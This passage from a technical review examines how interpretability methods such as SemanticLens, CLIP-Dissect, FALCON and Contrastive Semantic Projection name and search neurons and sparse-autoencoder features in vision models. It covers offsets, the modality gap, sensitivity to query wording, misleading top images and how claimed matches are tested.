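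Testing how well a method names units therefore cannot detect a unit's offset, however large. A method could name every unit correctly and still return the same few units for most searches. Both kinds of offset affect which matches pass a fixed threshold.

Some offsets reflect what the units represent. In a layer with many dog detectors, "dog" will have a high average score, and subtracting that average would make "dog" a less likely name for the units that detect dogs.

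### What the two corrections change

SemanticLens and CLIP-Dissect each correct for one kind of offset. SemanticLens's null text corrects for unit offsets, so it affects search and thresholds but not which label a unit gets. CLIP-Dissect's correction for common concepts handles concept offsets, so within a layer it affects only which label a unit gets.

Dreyer and colleagues write that subtracting the null term leads to "more faithful labelling", and cite their Supplementary Note D.4 as evidence. The experiments in that note vary the prompt template, the embedding model, the number of examples and the activation pooling method, but none compares labels with and without the null term. The main gain reported there comes from putting each label into a template. If every neuron receives its best label, removing the null term would not change any label, so the benchmark score would stay the same.

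Subtracting the null vector from the text vector before taking the cosine can give a unit a different name than subtracting the cosines does, because the cosine then divides by the length of the difference between the two vectors, which varies from concept to concept. Suppose a unit's vector has length one and a cosine of 0.20 with the null text, 0.24 with "dog" and 0.26 with "terrier". Subtracting cosines gives 0.04 for "dog" and 0.06 for "terrier", so the unit is named "terrier". If the text vectors lie at distances of 0.2 and 0.5 from the null vector, subtracting vectors first gives 0.04/0.2 = 0.20 for "dog" and 0.06/0.5 = 0.12 for "terrier", so the unit is named "dog".

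The null term may still improve search, but Note D.4 includes no test of this. In *From What to How*, Dreyer and colleagues subtract the same term when looking for features that no label fits. They flag strongly active features whose best score is low, so the null text affects which features count as unexpected.

### The modality gap and hubs

Image and text embeddings in CLIP form separate clusters, a separation called the modality gap. SemanticLens builds a vector for each unit from images and compares it with text embeddings, so every such comparison crosses the gap. If the gap lowered all cosine similarities equally, it would not change the rankings.

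Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, show why closing it can make matters worse. They estimate the gap as a vector $g$, the average image embedding minus the average text embedding. A simple correction moves each image embedding $x$ to $x-\alpha g$ and each text embedding $t_c$ to $t_c+\alpha g$. At $\alpha=0.5$ the two averages coincide. Before the vectors are rescaled to length one, the new score is

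$$(x-\alpha g)\cdot(t_c+\alpha g)=x\cdot t_c+\alpha\,x\cdot g-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c-\alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2 .$$

The term $\alpha\,x\cdot g$ depends only on the image, so it cannot change which class scores highest. The term $-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c$ is a concept offset that differs between classes and favours those with a large $b_c=-g\cdot t_c$.

A few of these classes can become hubs. A hub is generally a vector that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others, but Sato and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a class that receives a disproportionate share of the predictions. They tested CLIP on ten image-classification datasets. As they increased $\alpha$, the gap shrank steadily, but accuracy rose at first and then fell. At the most accurate setting, the correction turned 1,556 correct predictions into errors, and the five most common wrong classes in each dataset accounted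 for 39.1% of these errors on average. At the least accurate setting, it turned 33,804 correct predictions into errors, and the top five accounted for 67.2% on average.

The offset largely predicted which classes would become hubs. At $\alpha=0.5$, the rank correlation between $b_c$ and the number of predictions for a class averaged 0.74 across the datasets. When Sato and colleagues subtracted $\alpha b_c$ from the scores, predictions became less concentrated in every dataset, and accuracy partly recovered in most. This is good evidence that the offset helps cause the hubs.

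They also tried two other remedies. Centering the images and texts separately removed nearly all of the effect of $\alpha$, but it changed the accuracy of the uncorrected model, for better or worse depending on the dataset. The other remedy was cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which for a unit and a concept would replace the cosine with

$$2\cos(u,c)-r(u)-r(c),$$

where $r(u)$ is the unit's average cosine with its nearest concepts and $r(c)$ is the concept's average cosine with its nearest units. CSLS thus corrects for both kinds of offset. It roughly halved the loss of accuracy from too strong a correction, but accuracy still fell as predictions became more concentrated. CLIPRefine, which narrows the gap by training CLIP further, mostly avoided the problem.

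SemanticLens names a unit by the same operation used to classify a photograph, with the unit's vector in place of the photograph's, so the same correction could give many units the same few names. In a search, the query is fixed and the units vary. The term $-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c$ is then constant, but $\alpha\,x\cdot g$ differs from unit to unit, so some units could become hubs. Sato and colleagues limit their conclusions to classification and think that narrowing the gap may still help retrieval.

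A name can be frequent because its concept is common, rather than because the name is a hub. One of the ten datasets, Caltech101, has many more images of some classes than of others. CLIPRefine raised accuracy on it from 85.7% to 87.1% while predictions became slightly more concentrated, because the correct answers are concentrated too. The same may be true of the many "dog" neurons in ResNet50v2. A better check than counting names is whether the units that share a name have top images in common.

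### Sensitivity to wording

Rewording a query changes its vector, and this can raise one unit's score and lower another's. An offset correction cannot undo such a change.

In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) measured how much a query's wording affects CLIP's image search results. They took 190 queries from a video-search competition and ranked about a million video frames for each. They then edited the queries without substantially changing their meaning and compared the new rankings with the originals. Their measure of instability is 0 if two rankings are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Differences near the top of the list count more.

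The baseline instability in the statistical model was 0.568. Paraphrasing a query, replacing words with synonyms, and reducing the query to its keywords or nouns changed the rankings most. Shuffling the remaining words mattered less, which suggests that CLIP often ignores word order. Adding a full stop should not have changed the results, but it did, though less than paraphrasing.

To find such overreactions, Tran and Rossetto define brittleness as

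$$\log\left(\frac{\text{instability}\times\text{average distance between queries}}{\text{distance the edit moved the query}}\right).$$

Suppose the average distance between queries is 0.5. A paraphrase that moves the query by 0.2 and causes an instability of 0.6 has a ratio of 1.5. A full stop that moves it by 0.01 and causes an instability of 0.2 has a ratio of 10. By this measure, the models were most brittle to trivial edits, such as changes of punctuation.

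Better text encoders helped only partly. The two most robust models were one fine-tuned on character-level changes and one that uses a large language model as its text encoder. The second handled paraphrases better than the others but did poorly when a query was reduced to keywords, and many people would search for a unit by keyword.

A search over units may be more stable than these results suggest, because a layer may have only a few thousand units, while a million video frames contain many near-ties. But wording does affect the names that units receive. Note D.4 of the SemanticLens paper compares plain labels with labels in the template "a photograph of a", using three embedding models. The scores come from the test with generated pictures that was also used in the earlier comparison of the two methods.

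| Embedding model | SemanticLens, plain | SemanticLens, template | CLIP-Dissect, plain | CLIP-Dissect, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 0.454 | 0.518 | 0.577 | 0.586 |
| LAION's CLIP | 0.435 | 0.491 | 0.569 | 0.580 |
| Mobile-CLIP | 0.497 | 0.542 | 0.576 | 0.576 |

Changing the template or the embedding model affects SemanticLens much more than CLIP-Dissect. This may be because CLIP-Dissect has two safeguards that SemanticLens lacks when naming a unit. CLIP-Dissect compares the words with each other on every image, which cancels out anything that raises all of an image's scores equally, and it corrects for common concepts, which removes part of the concept offsets.

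The practical remedy is to average several phrasings, as Dreyer and colleagues do. Anyone using a search in an audit could also run each phrasing separately. If "watermark" and "a watermark" return different units, the top unit from either search is weak evidence on its own.

### Ambiguous words, compound nouns and written text

A stable ranking can still mix up concepts. The text "crane" has one vector, although it can refer to a bird or a machine. If a model has a unit for each meaning, both units may receive the name "crane", and a search for "crane" may return either one.

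In *From What to How*, Dreyer and colleagues looked for such confusions in CLIP. They trained an SAE on its image embeddings and estimated how much each feature usually contributes to the match between an ImageNet class name and images of that class. They then collected images from outside the class that still matched its name well. If a feature's contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual level, they flagged the feature and inspected the images by hand.

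A search for CLIP's failures found 76 cases involving ambiguous words, 78 involving compound nouns, 21 involving text written in the image and 57 involving spurious correlations, where something that often accompanies the object is enough to produce a match. A compound noun such as "Egyptian cat" can produce a wrong match when an image fits only part of the name. A word written in the image can produce a match even if the object is missing. Because the search looked specifically for failures, the counts don't measure how often CLIP makes such errors, but they show that the problem extends well beyond a few famous examples.

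Larger CLIP models separated the true images from the misleading ones more reliably. Templates and detailed descriptions also helped, especially with written text. Templates helped less with ambiguous words, probably because "an image of a crane" is as ambiguous as "crane". Searching for "construction crane" would be clearer, although compound nouns have their own problems.

SemanticLens accepts images as queries, so an auditor can avoid the ambiguity of the word "crane" by searching with several photographs of construction cranes. This also avoids the modality gap, because the query and the unit vectors then both come from images. Classifiers trained on labelled image embeddings handled ambiguous words and written text much better than text queries did, but they were more vulnerable to spurious correlations. Similarly, if all the photographs show a crane against a blue sky, the search may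 return a unit for sky.

### When the list lacks the right word

When the right word is missing from the list, a method without a threshold returns the next best one. A threshold helps most with units that are far from every word on the list, and less when a wrong word is close. If the list lacks "violin", for example, "guitar" may easily score higher than the null text for a violin unit and pass the threshold.

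Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, matched each SAE feature's direction to the word with the highest cosine in a large vocabulary, then applied stricter checks to whether that name was valid. One of their SAEs had thousands of features but only 140 valid names. One feature that passed, "smile", had a cosine of 0.59 with its name, and both its top images and its top captions were about smiling. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that some of the other features may represent concepts too complex for the words in their vocabulary.

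The right threshold depends on the model as well as the list. Dorszewski and colleagues used each layer's mean as its cut-off. These means averaged 0.17 for three of their vision transformers and 0.21 for the fourth, DINOv2. Because the cut-off was always the mean, every model had a similar number of labelled neurons, about 310 to 330 of the 768 per layer. A fixed threshold would have given DINOv2 more labelled concepts than the others, and its neurons may really be easier to name.

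An adaptive threshold can also apply to a single unit. According to Dreyer and colleagues, the labelling method WWW uses one to select a set of labels for a neuron instead of a single label. A set helps when several words fit about equally well, though the threshold can't supply a word that isn't among the candidates. If the threshold is the unit's average score plus a fixed margin, it also cancels the unit's offset, because the offset raises the average and the best score equally.

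Comparing the chosen labels with random ones can show that a list of labels is unsuitable for a whole layer. On the scale used in the table above, random labels from Broden scored 0.51 in an early layer of ResNet50v2, and SemanticLens scored 0.53. In the last layer, random labels scored 0.09 and SemanticLens scored 0.45. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the labels may not suit the early layers, where the neurons respond to most of the concepts at similar strengths. SemanticLens's scores alone would have hidden this, because it scored higher in the early layer, where its labels were barely better than random.

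### Fields the embedding model knows poorly

Even a complete list of concepts doesn't help if the embedding model hasn't learned to match its words to images. An ordinary CLIP model was probably trained on few images with captions about a blue-white veil on a skin lesion, so a high cosine similarity between a unit and that phrase may be little evidence that the unit represents the concept. This is why the studies of melanoma and breast X-rays used specialist models.

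It is hard to say how much a specialist model improves the names, because the comparison of embedding models in Note D.4 covers only general models and classifiers of everyday objects. A comparable test in medicine would need reliable pictures of each medical concept, which a general image generator may not be able to make.

Specialist models can also rely on shortcuts. The melanoma classifier in *From What to How*, which was sensitive to added red, used embeddings from such a model. Dreyer and colleagues found that two of its most influential SAE features responded to red or pink tints in the background and contributed on average 4.9% and 2.8% of the relevance for the output. The embeddings therefore encode tint as well as lesions, and two crops may lie close together partly because both are red. Before trusting a label in a specialist field, it helps to check whether the unit's top images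 share a tint, a ruler or a camera type.

### Features that serve both images and text

A related problem is that many features of SAEs trained on CLIP's embeddings are active only for images or only for texts. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, call a dictionary of such features "split". In a completely split dictionary, a photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog" share no active features, even though CLIP places them close together. Naming an image-only feature by comparing it with words can then give an arbitrary result.

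Their remedy is to train the SAE on pairs of images and captions, with an extra penalty. If $z$ and $w$ are the feature activations for an image and its caption, the penalty is

$$\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}.$$

Suppose the image activates one feature with a strength of 3 and the caption activates one with a strength of 4. The penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 if these are different features and $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ if they are the same, so training favours using the same feature for both. Kaushik and colleagues also hide the same random features from both members of a pair during training, so the SAE has to represent both using the same remaining set. Finally, they give images and texts separate bias vectors, so the features don't have to account for the difference between the image and text averages.

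They tested the result by classifying images with the SAE activations alone. This works only if images and class names activate some of the same features. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Representation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Top-K SAE | 65.7 | 41.8 | 30.3 |
| With the penalty | 80.8 | 52.6 | 35.4 |
| With the penalty and masking | 84.2 | 55.4 | 37.3 |
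| Original CLIP embeddings | 91.6 | 68.7 | 68.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from the penalty. But on ImageNet, even the best SAE performs far worse than the original embeddings, so the shared features still lack much of the information needed to match images with fine-grained class names.

Kaushik and colleagues also give an example of better names. They trained a classifier to recognise blonde hair and looked up which features contributed most to it. With the standard SAE, the names of these features included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". With the new SAE, they included "blond girl" and "blonde woman", which suggests that the classifier may associate blonde hair with women. This is only one case, but the unrelated names would have misled anyone auditing the classifier.

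They prove that any split dictionary for a set of aligned pairs can be turned into one in which the two items in each pair share a feature. However, the proof allows one extra feature for every pair in the data, so it doesn't show that a dictionary of practical size can avoid splitting.

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) build the sparse features into CLIP itself. They make the final embedding 72 times wider, with 55,296 entries, and set negative values to zero. Otherwise, they train the model much like an ordinary CLIP, on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. In the main version, only 0.66% of the entries are active for a typical input.

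Making the embeddings sparse did not reduce classification accuracy, which averaged 75.6% over six general benchmarks, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP model trained as a baseline. The sparse model was worse at retrieval. It ranked the right image first for 43.7% of captions, compared with 45.5% for the ordinary model, and the right caption first for 59.9% of images, compared with 62.7%. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while the captions in this test often describe several objects. The sparse model also has more parameters, about 14% more in the image encoder, so its small advantage in classification may not come from sparsity.

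Qin and colleagues name each feature by running 98,619 words through the text encoder and choosing the word that activates the feature most. The same activations make individual matches easier to explain. No activation is negative, so the cosine between an image and a text is a sum of contributions from the features active in both. If a picture of a building site matches "crane", we can list the features responsible and check whether they represent machinery, birds or written text.

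In a slightly sparser version of the model, most features responded to both images and text, and Qin and colleagues found that the top words and images agreed for most of the features they examined. But a feature that responds to both can still combine several concepts. One responded to dog roses and rose hips. Another had top images of British money, buildings and food, while its top words were mostly city names.

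## Whether a unit's strongest examples show what it responds to

Even if an embedding model matched words and images perfectly, a unit could still get the wrong name, because many methods use only the inputs that activate it most. SemanticLens uses about 30 images per unit, and CLIP-Dissect's SoftWPMI uses 100 out of 50,000. Something that accompanies the unit's concept may appear in nearly all of these images. The images may also show unrelated concepts, and they don't show how the unit behaves at lower activations.

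### Companions of the concept

Bouanani and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to cartons. Cats like to sit in cartons, so many of the unit's top images show cats, and a method that uses only those images may name the unit "cat". A search for "cat" may then return the carton unit. Averaging over more top images doesn't help, because it removes only what varies between them.

If the unit is barely active on an image of a cat without a carton, the cat is not what activates the unit. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) builds this test into a naming method called FALCON.

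1. FALCON collects the images on which the unit's activation exceeds a high threshold, and crops each one to the region responsible.
2. For each crop, it finds the five captions with the highest CLIP cosine in a collection of 400 million, and splits them into words and phrases.
3. A word's score for one crop is the highest cosine among the captions that contain it, or zero if none do. The average over all crops is its final score.
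4. FALCON then looks for contrasting images, on which this unit is weakly active but the model's other units behave much as they do on the top images.
5. It names the contrasting images in the same way and discards every word that also describes them.

For step 4, let $h(x)$ be the model's list of activations for image $x$, scaled to length one, and let $h_{-i}(x)$ be the same list without unit $i$. If $\bar h_{-i}$ is the average of the shortened lists over the top images, a contrasting image must satisfy

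$$h_i(x)<\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad h_{-i}(x)\cdot\bar h_{-i}\ge 0.7,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the unit's average activation.

One unit's top images showed the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. The two highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30). The more specific words "corded", "komondor", "coat" and "shaggy" scored between 0.16 and 0.29. The contrasting images also showed white dogs, so FALCON discarded "white" and "dog" and kept the other four words.

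The remaining words identify the unit much better, but the removed words were also accurate, since a Komondor is a white dog. FALCON finds what distinguishes a unit's images from similar ones, so it can remove words that are true of all the unit's images. Someone who later searches the names for "dog" will miss this unit, although it responds to a kind of dog.

Kalibhat and colleagues asked people to choose between descriptions of 115 features. Participants preferred FALCON's descriptions 86.4% of the time, MILAN's 13.5% and Network Dissection's 0.1%. MILAN trains a network to describe a unit's top images. However, participants saw the top images alongside a contrasting set and had to pick the words that fitted only the top images. FALCON selects its words by the same rule, so the comparison favoured it.

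FALCON also leaves most units unnamed. It names a unit only if more than ten images activate it at least 16 standard deviations above the model's mean. Between 6% and 26% of the units in six self-supervised models met this condition, but only 0.7% did in a ResNet-50 trained with labels. These figures are low partly because the threshold is strict.

### Projecting out the companion

Bouanani and colleagues object that discarding whole words is too crude, because a word can be partly relevant. Their method, Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), keeps all the candidate names and changes the unit's vector instead. It pairs each top image with a contrasting image, the one closest to it in CLIP's space among those that activate the unit less than average. If $p$ and $n$ are the embeddings of the top image and its contrasting image, both of length one, CSP computes

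$$v=p-\gamma\,(p\cdot n)\,n .$$

The product $p\cdot n$ measures how much of $p$ lies in the direction of $n$. CSP removes all of that part when $\gamma=1$ and none of it when $\gamma=0$. It then adds up the results for all the top images, weighting images with higher activations more, and chooses the name whose embedding has the largest inner product with the sum.

Suppose the first axis of a plane stands for "carton" and the second for "cat". A top image of a cat in a carton has the embedding $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the contrasting image, a cat on its own, has $(0, 1)$. Their inner product is 0.8, so full projection subtracts $(0, 0.8)$ and leaves $(0.6, 0)$.

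| $\gamma$ | Result | Cosine with "carton" | Cosine with "cat" | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | cat |
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.83 | 0.55 | carton |
| 1 | (0.6, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | carton |

The name changes at $\gamma=0.25$, so in this example a weak projection would be enough.

Bouanani and colleagues tested the method on 200 units from each of four models, with the class names of a larger version of ImageNet as candidates. They generated pictures of each chosen class and divided the unit's average activation on them by its highest activation on any probing image. The table shows the results as percentages.

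| Units | SemanticLens | CLIP-Dissect | CSP, $\gamma=0.5$ | CSP, $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 37.4 | 37.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.2 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 34.4 |
| Top-K SAE of CLIP | 50.4 | 53.2 | 57.3 | 57.2 |
| Standard SAE of CLIP | 29.0 | 33.4 | 32.3 | 34.7 |

The standard errors are about two points, so the lead on ResNet-101 is weak evidence by itself. When all the units are combined, though, the gains of full projection over both older methods are statistically significant. Simply subtracting the average contrasting embedding from the average top embedding scored 28.4 on ResNet-50, hardly better than SemanticLens. Some of CSP's advantage may come from weighting the images by activation, which the experiments do not test separately.

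Almost all of the top images for one SAE feature contained spiders, and the older methods named it "spider" or "garden spider", but pictures of those animals barely activated it. CSP produced the name "spider web". The feature's fifth-strongest image supports this name because it showed a web with no spider.

Contrasting images can also help a model propose names. Bouanani and colleagues showed a vision-language model nine top images and nine contrasting ones, and asked what only the first set had in common. For 200 features, this gave 529 different names out of 600, compared with 390 when the model saw only the top images. Adding such names to the candidate list raised CSP's score on ResNet-50 from 34.4 to 41.2. Names proposed from the top images alone raised it to 39.1, so most of the gain came from adding better-fitting names to the list.

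### When the projection removes too much

The projection works if the contrasting image contains the companion but not the concept. For a feature that responded to elephants, the closest weakly activating images showed other animals from the same habitat. Removing what they shared with elephants removed much of the "animal" part of the vector, so CSP named the feature "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma=0.5$, CSP chose "African elephant".

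The risk grows as the two images become more alike. If their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.96, full projection leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1-0.96^2}=0.28$, so small accidental differences between the images can determine the name. In a test on 64 SAE features of a CLIP model for skin lesions, the two sets of images had an average similarity of 0.96.

Bouanani and colleagues had no suitable image generator for this test, so they measured the correlation between each feature's activations and a second dermatology model's estimates of how well the images fitted the name. The table gives the correlations multiplied by 100 for three lists of candidate names.

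| Method | Eight diagnoses | Plus names from top images | Plus names from top and contrasting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5 | 22.8 | 22.9 |
| SemanticLens | 18.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| CSP, $\gamma=0.5$ | 16.7 | 21.6 | 25.3 |
| CSP, $\gamma=1$ | 12.2 | 18.1 | 21.6 |

With only the eight diagnoses to choose from, CSP did worse than both older methods. Its best result, 25.3, is only about one standard error above CLIP-Dissect's. CSP did improve some individual names. For one feature, several methods chose "trichoscopic close-up", which is a type of photograph. The contrasting images were also of that type, and CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

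The best value of $\gamma$ was between 0.9 and 1 on ordinary photographs but about 0.5 here, so users in a new field would have to tune it on separate data. Some datasets, such as one where every dog stands on grass, contain no good contrasting images.

These experiments tested only naming. In a search for "elephant", a unit whose vector has lost its animal part might rank low, so anyone using projected vectors for search should probably also search the original ones.

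### Averaging over two concepts

A unit's top images can also be misleading even when the unit responds to everything in them. Suppose half of the images show dogs, with embedding $(1,0)$, and half show cars, with embedding $(0,1)$. The average embedding, $(0.5, 0.5)$, has a cosine of 0.71 with each concept but 1.0 with any concept halfway between them, perhaps "dog in a car", even if the unit never responds to that combination.

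This affects both naming units and searching for them. The unit gets the name "dog in a car", and a search for that phrase ranks it first. In a search for "dog", it ranks below every unit whose cosine with that word is above 0.71. Real CLIP embeddings of different objects are rarely at right angles, which reduces the problem. If the two embeddings have a cosine of 0.4, their average has a cosine of 0.84 with each.

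An uneven mixture hides the rarer concept. If 24 of 30 images show dogs and 6 show cars, the average is $(0.8, 0.2)$, and its cosine is 0.97 with "dog" and 0.24 with "car". The name "dog" is reasonable, but a search for "car" will probably miss the unit.

Dreyer and colleagues suspect that such mixtures explain some of the low scores in their audit of VGG-16. A unit that responds to two valid concepts may match neither well enough, so the audit may flag it as unexpected. Their measure of polysemanticity splits a unit's images into two clusters, but their search uses a single average.

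The natural remedy is to cluster the images first and keep one vector for each cluster. If $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m$ are the cluster averages for unit $u$, its score for a concept with embedding $c$ becomes

$$s(u,c)=\max_k\cos(\mu_k,c).$$

In the even mixture, "dog" and "car" now score 1.0, and "dog in a car" falls to 0.71. But someone has to choose the number of clusters, and a unit with more vectors is more likely to match a query by accident. Splitting a pure dog unit into terriers and poodles barely harms a search for "dog", but may make the unit's name too narrow.

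Kalibhat and colleagues instead look at images that activate several units at once. One unit responded to both fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, and another to both rockets and morel mushrooms. Images that strongly activated both units showed only morel-like textures, while images that activated the first unit together with a third showed coral reefs. Their method, FALCON, lists the strongly active units for each image, groups images with the same list, and keeps groups that have more than ten images and a high average similarity in CLIP's embedding space.

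This method names combinations that no single unit represents, much like the groups of units that Zhang and colleagues study. It does not name each unit individually, so it is more useful for learning what a layer represents than for deciding which single unit to switch off.

### The rest of the activation range

Clustering cannot recover a concept that is missing from the top images altogether. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect on the output those images account for. They switched off each channel of a ResNet-50 in turn and recorded the changes in accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 ImageNet images. If $I(x)$ is the average of the two effects on image $x$, each as a fraction of the model's total, and $T$ is a set of top images, the share of the unit's effect that falls on $T$ is

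$$\frac{\sum_{x\in T}|I(x)|}{\sum_{x}|I(x)|}.$$

| Top images | Share of all images | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.52% | 2.01% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

MILAN uses a unit's top 15 images, which account for about 0.3% of the effect, and SoftWPMI uses the top 100, which account for about 1.5%. The top 100 have about 7.6 times the effect of 100 randomly chosen images, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total.

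These shares probably exaggerate how much meaning lies in the lower activations. The formula adds up absolute values, so many tiny changes count even if they are little more than noise. Switching a channel off also removes its usual background level, which can affect images unrelated to its concept. Still, the figures are a strong reason not to predict the effect of switching off a unit from its top images alone.

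One channel responds to snow and skiing at high activations, but to dog-like animals at lower activations. Methods that use only the top images describe the snow without mentioning the dogs.

Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts. Let $q_i$ be the unit's activation on image $i$, and let $P_{ci}$ be the probability that image $i$ contains concept $c$. The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a CLIP-like model whose training treats each image-text pair separately, which suits images with several concepts. The first step is to find weights $w_c$ that minimise

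$$\sum_i\Big(q_i-\sum_c w_cP_{ci}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_c|w_c|,$$

where the second term pushes most weights to zero. (The full penalty also contains a small term in the squared weights.) Next, a greedy search builds a shorter description. At each step it tries the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and adds the one that improves the predictions most. It stops at ten concepts, or when the correlation between predicted and actual activations would rise by less than 0.02. Finally, it refits the weights of the chosen concepts.

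As an invented example, the snow channel might be described as $3\times\text{snow}+1\times\text{dog}$. This description predicts an activation of 3 for a ski slope, 1 for a dog indoors and 4 for a dog in the snow. The name "snow" alone would not predict the activation for the dog indoors.

On new images, the SigLIP version's predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the actual activations in the last block of ResNet-50, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's names and 0.12 for Network Dissection's. Its descriptions averaged 4.7 concepts, so their length alone probably accounted for some of the improvement. But in ViT-B/16, where the descriptions averaged only 1.8 concepts, the correlation was about twice CLIP-Dissect's (0.35 against 0.17).

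The descriptions are still far from complete. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced a unit's activations with the predicted ones, the average score was 0.07, where 0 is the score for always using the unit's mean and 1 is the score for a perfect prediction. They suspect that many neurons have no short description. The method also does not account for where in an image a concept appears, which makes early layers harder to describe.

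Bouanani and colleagues later compared Linear Explanations with CSP. The names from Linear Explanations correlated best with activations over the whole range, with an average correlation of 0.28 against 0.24 for CSP. Pictures generated from CSP's names activated the units more strongly, so the top images are still good evidence for finding inputs that strongly activate a unit.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) studied how neurons respond to text categories such as business and science, and examined whether a unit's activation level can distinguish between its concepts.

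*Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that a neuron's activations for each category form a roughly bell-shaped distribution. These distributions overlapped little in the neurons most relevant to a category and heavily in the least relevant ones. In one neuron that responded to several categories, the distributions were partly separate, while in another they were completely mixed. Activation level can therefore distinguish some of a unit's concepts, but not all.

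Other researchers describe each part of a unit's activation range separately. Oikarinen and Weng mention a method that divides the range into five parts and needs 15 concepts per neuron, which they consider hard to understand. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) adds a way for a person to see what a shortened description leaves out. For a chosen part of the range, the method collects the images where the unit is active but the description does not apply, and shows a random sample with the active regions marked.

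### Concepts that lower the activation

Some concepts matter because they make a unit less active. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the unit's activation. For example, a unit that helps recognise Irish setters might respond to the setter's snout and become less active when the image contains another breed's snout. Its top images would show setters and would not reveal the effect of the other breed's snout.

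To find such concepts, Hesse and colleagues looked for the image patches with the lowest activation, measured before the network sets negative values to zero. They then pasted these patches into a corner of each unit's 100 top images. In VGG-19, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94, but only to 2.68 with random patches. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.03, but only to 0.16 with random patches. The effect was smaller in ViT-B/16. Because the patches lowered the activation even in other images, they probably contain something that suppresses the unit.

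As Hesse and colleagues point out, Linear Explanations misses much of this because it uses activations taken after negative values are set to zero. A concept that suppresses a unit then looks the same as one that has no effect on it.

An audit may need to check whether a model uses the absence of a feature as evidence. Hesse and colleagues trained a skin-lesion classifier on images in which every benign lesion came with a coloured patch, then trained a version that could not use the patch as evidence for "benign". This version still used the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant", and recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when they had a patch. Blocking both uses raised this to 43%. The strongest examples of "malignant" would not have revealed the problem, because none of the malignant training images contained a patch.

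### How names change with the probing dataset

A unit's strongest examples also depend on which images the researchers collected. Yan and colleagues resample the probing dataset to measure how much this affects the name given to the unit.

1. They draw 100 new datasets of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some images appear several times and others not at all.
2. They name the unit separately on each dataset and count how often each name occurs.
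3. Starting with the most frequent name, they add names to a set until it covers at least 95 of the 100 runs.

If "dog" wins 70 times, "fur" 26 times and "grass" 4 times, the set is "dog, fur", so a user knows that the data do not clearly favour one name. On ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable and concrete names than CLIP-Dissect, whose names were more varied and included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". But CLIP-Dissect sometimes found concepts that Network Dissection missed. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the location of each concept in the image.

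They also derive a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right name. But as printed, the bound falls to zero when all 100 runs agree, so the formula appears to contain an error. The proof also assumes that the runs are independent, although they all reuse the same images.

Their analysis of rare concepts is more useful. Suppose we score a match by the AUC, here the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. If a fraction $\rho$ of $n$ probing images contain the concept, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured AUC is within

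$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

of its true value. With 10,000 images and $\delta=0.05$, this margin is 0.06 for a concept in 5% of the images, but 0.43 for a concept in 0.1% of them, which is almost useless. These are worst-case margins, and typical errors are smaller. But simulations also showed that the AUC converges slowly for rare concepts, so a specific name such as "Komondor" needs far more probing images than "dog".

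Resampling cannot reveal a problem that affects the whole dataset. Yan and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model with a unit that seems to represent lung opacity but responds to one hospital's markings. If the opacity and the markings always occur together in the probing images, all 100 runs may produce the same wrong name. Images from another hospital would be a better test.

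## How a claimed match is tested

Naming a unit "dog" implies that it is active when the input contains a dog, that it is inactive otherwise, and that it affects the model's output in a way that fits the name. A unit that is active on every photograph fails the second condition, and one that is active only on a single terrier fails the first. A unit can meet both conditions and still have no effect on the output.

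### A pet unit and four names

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the first two claims with a unit that is active only on pets. The probing images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the unit is active on the first three. In the table, precision is the share of the images activating the unit that also fit the name, and recall is the share of the images fitting the name that also activate the unit.

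| Name | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

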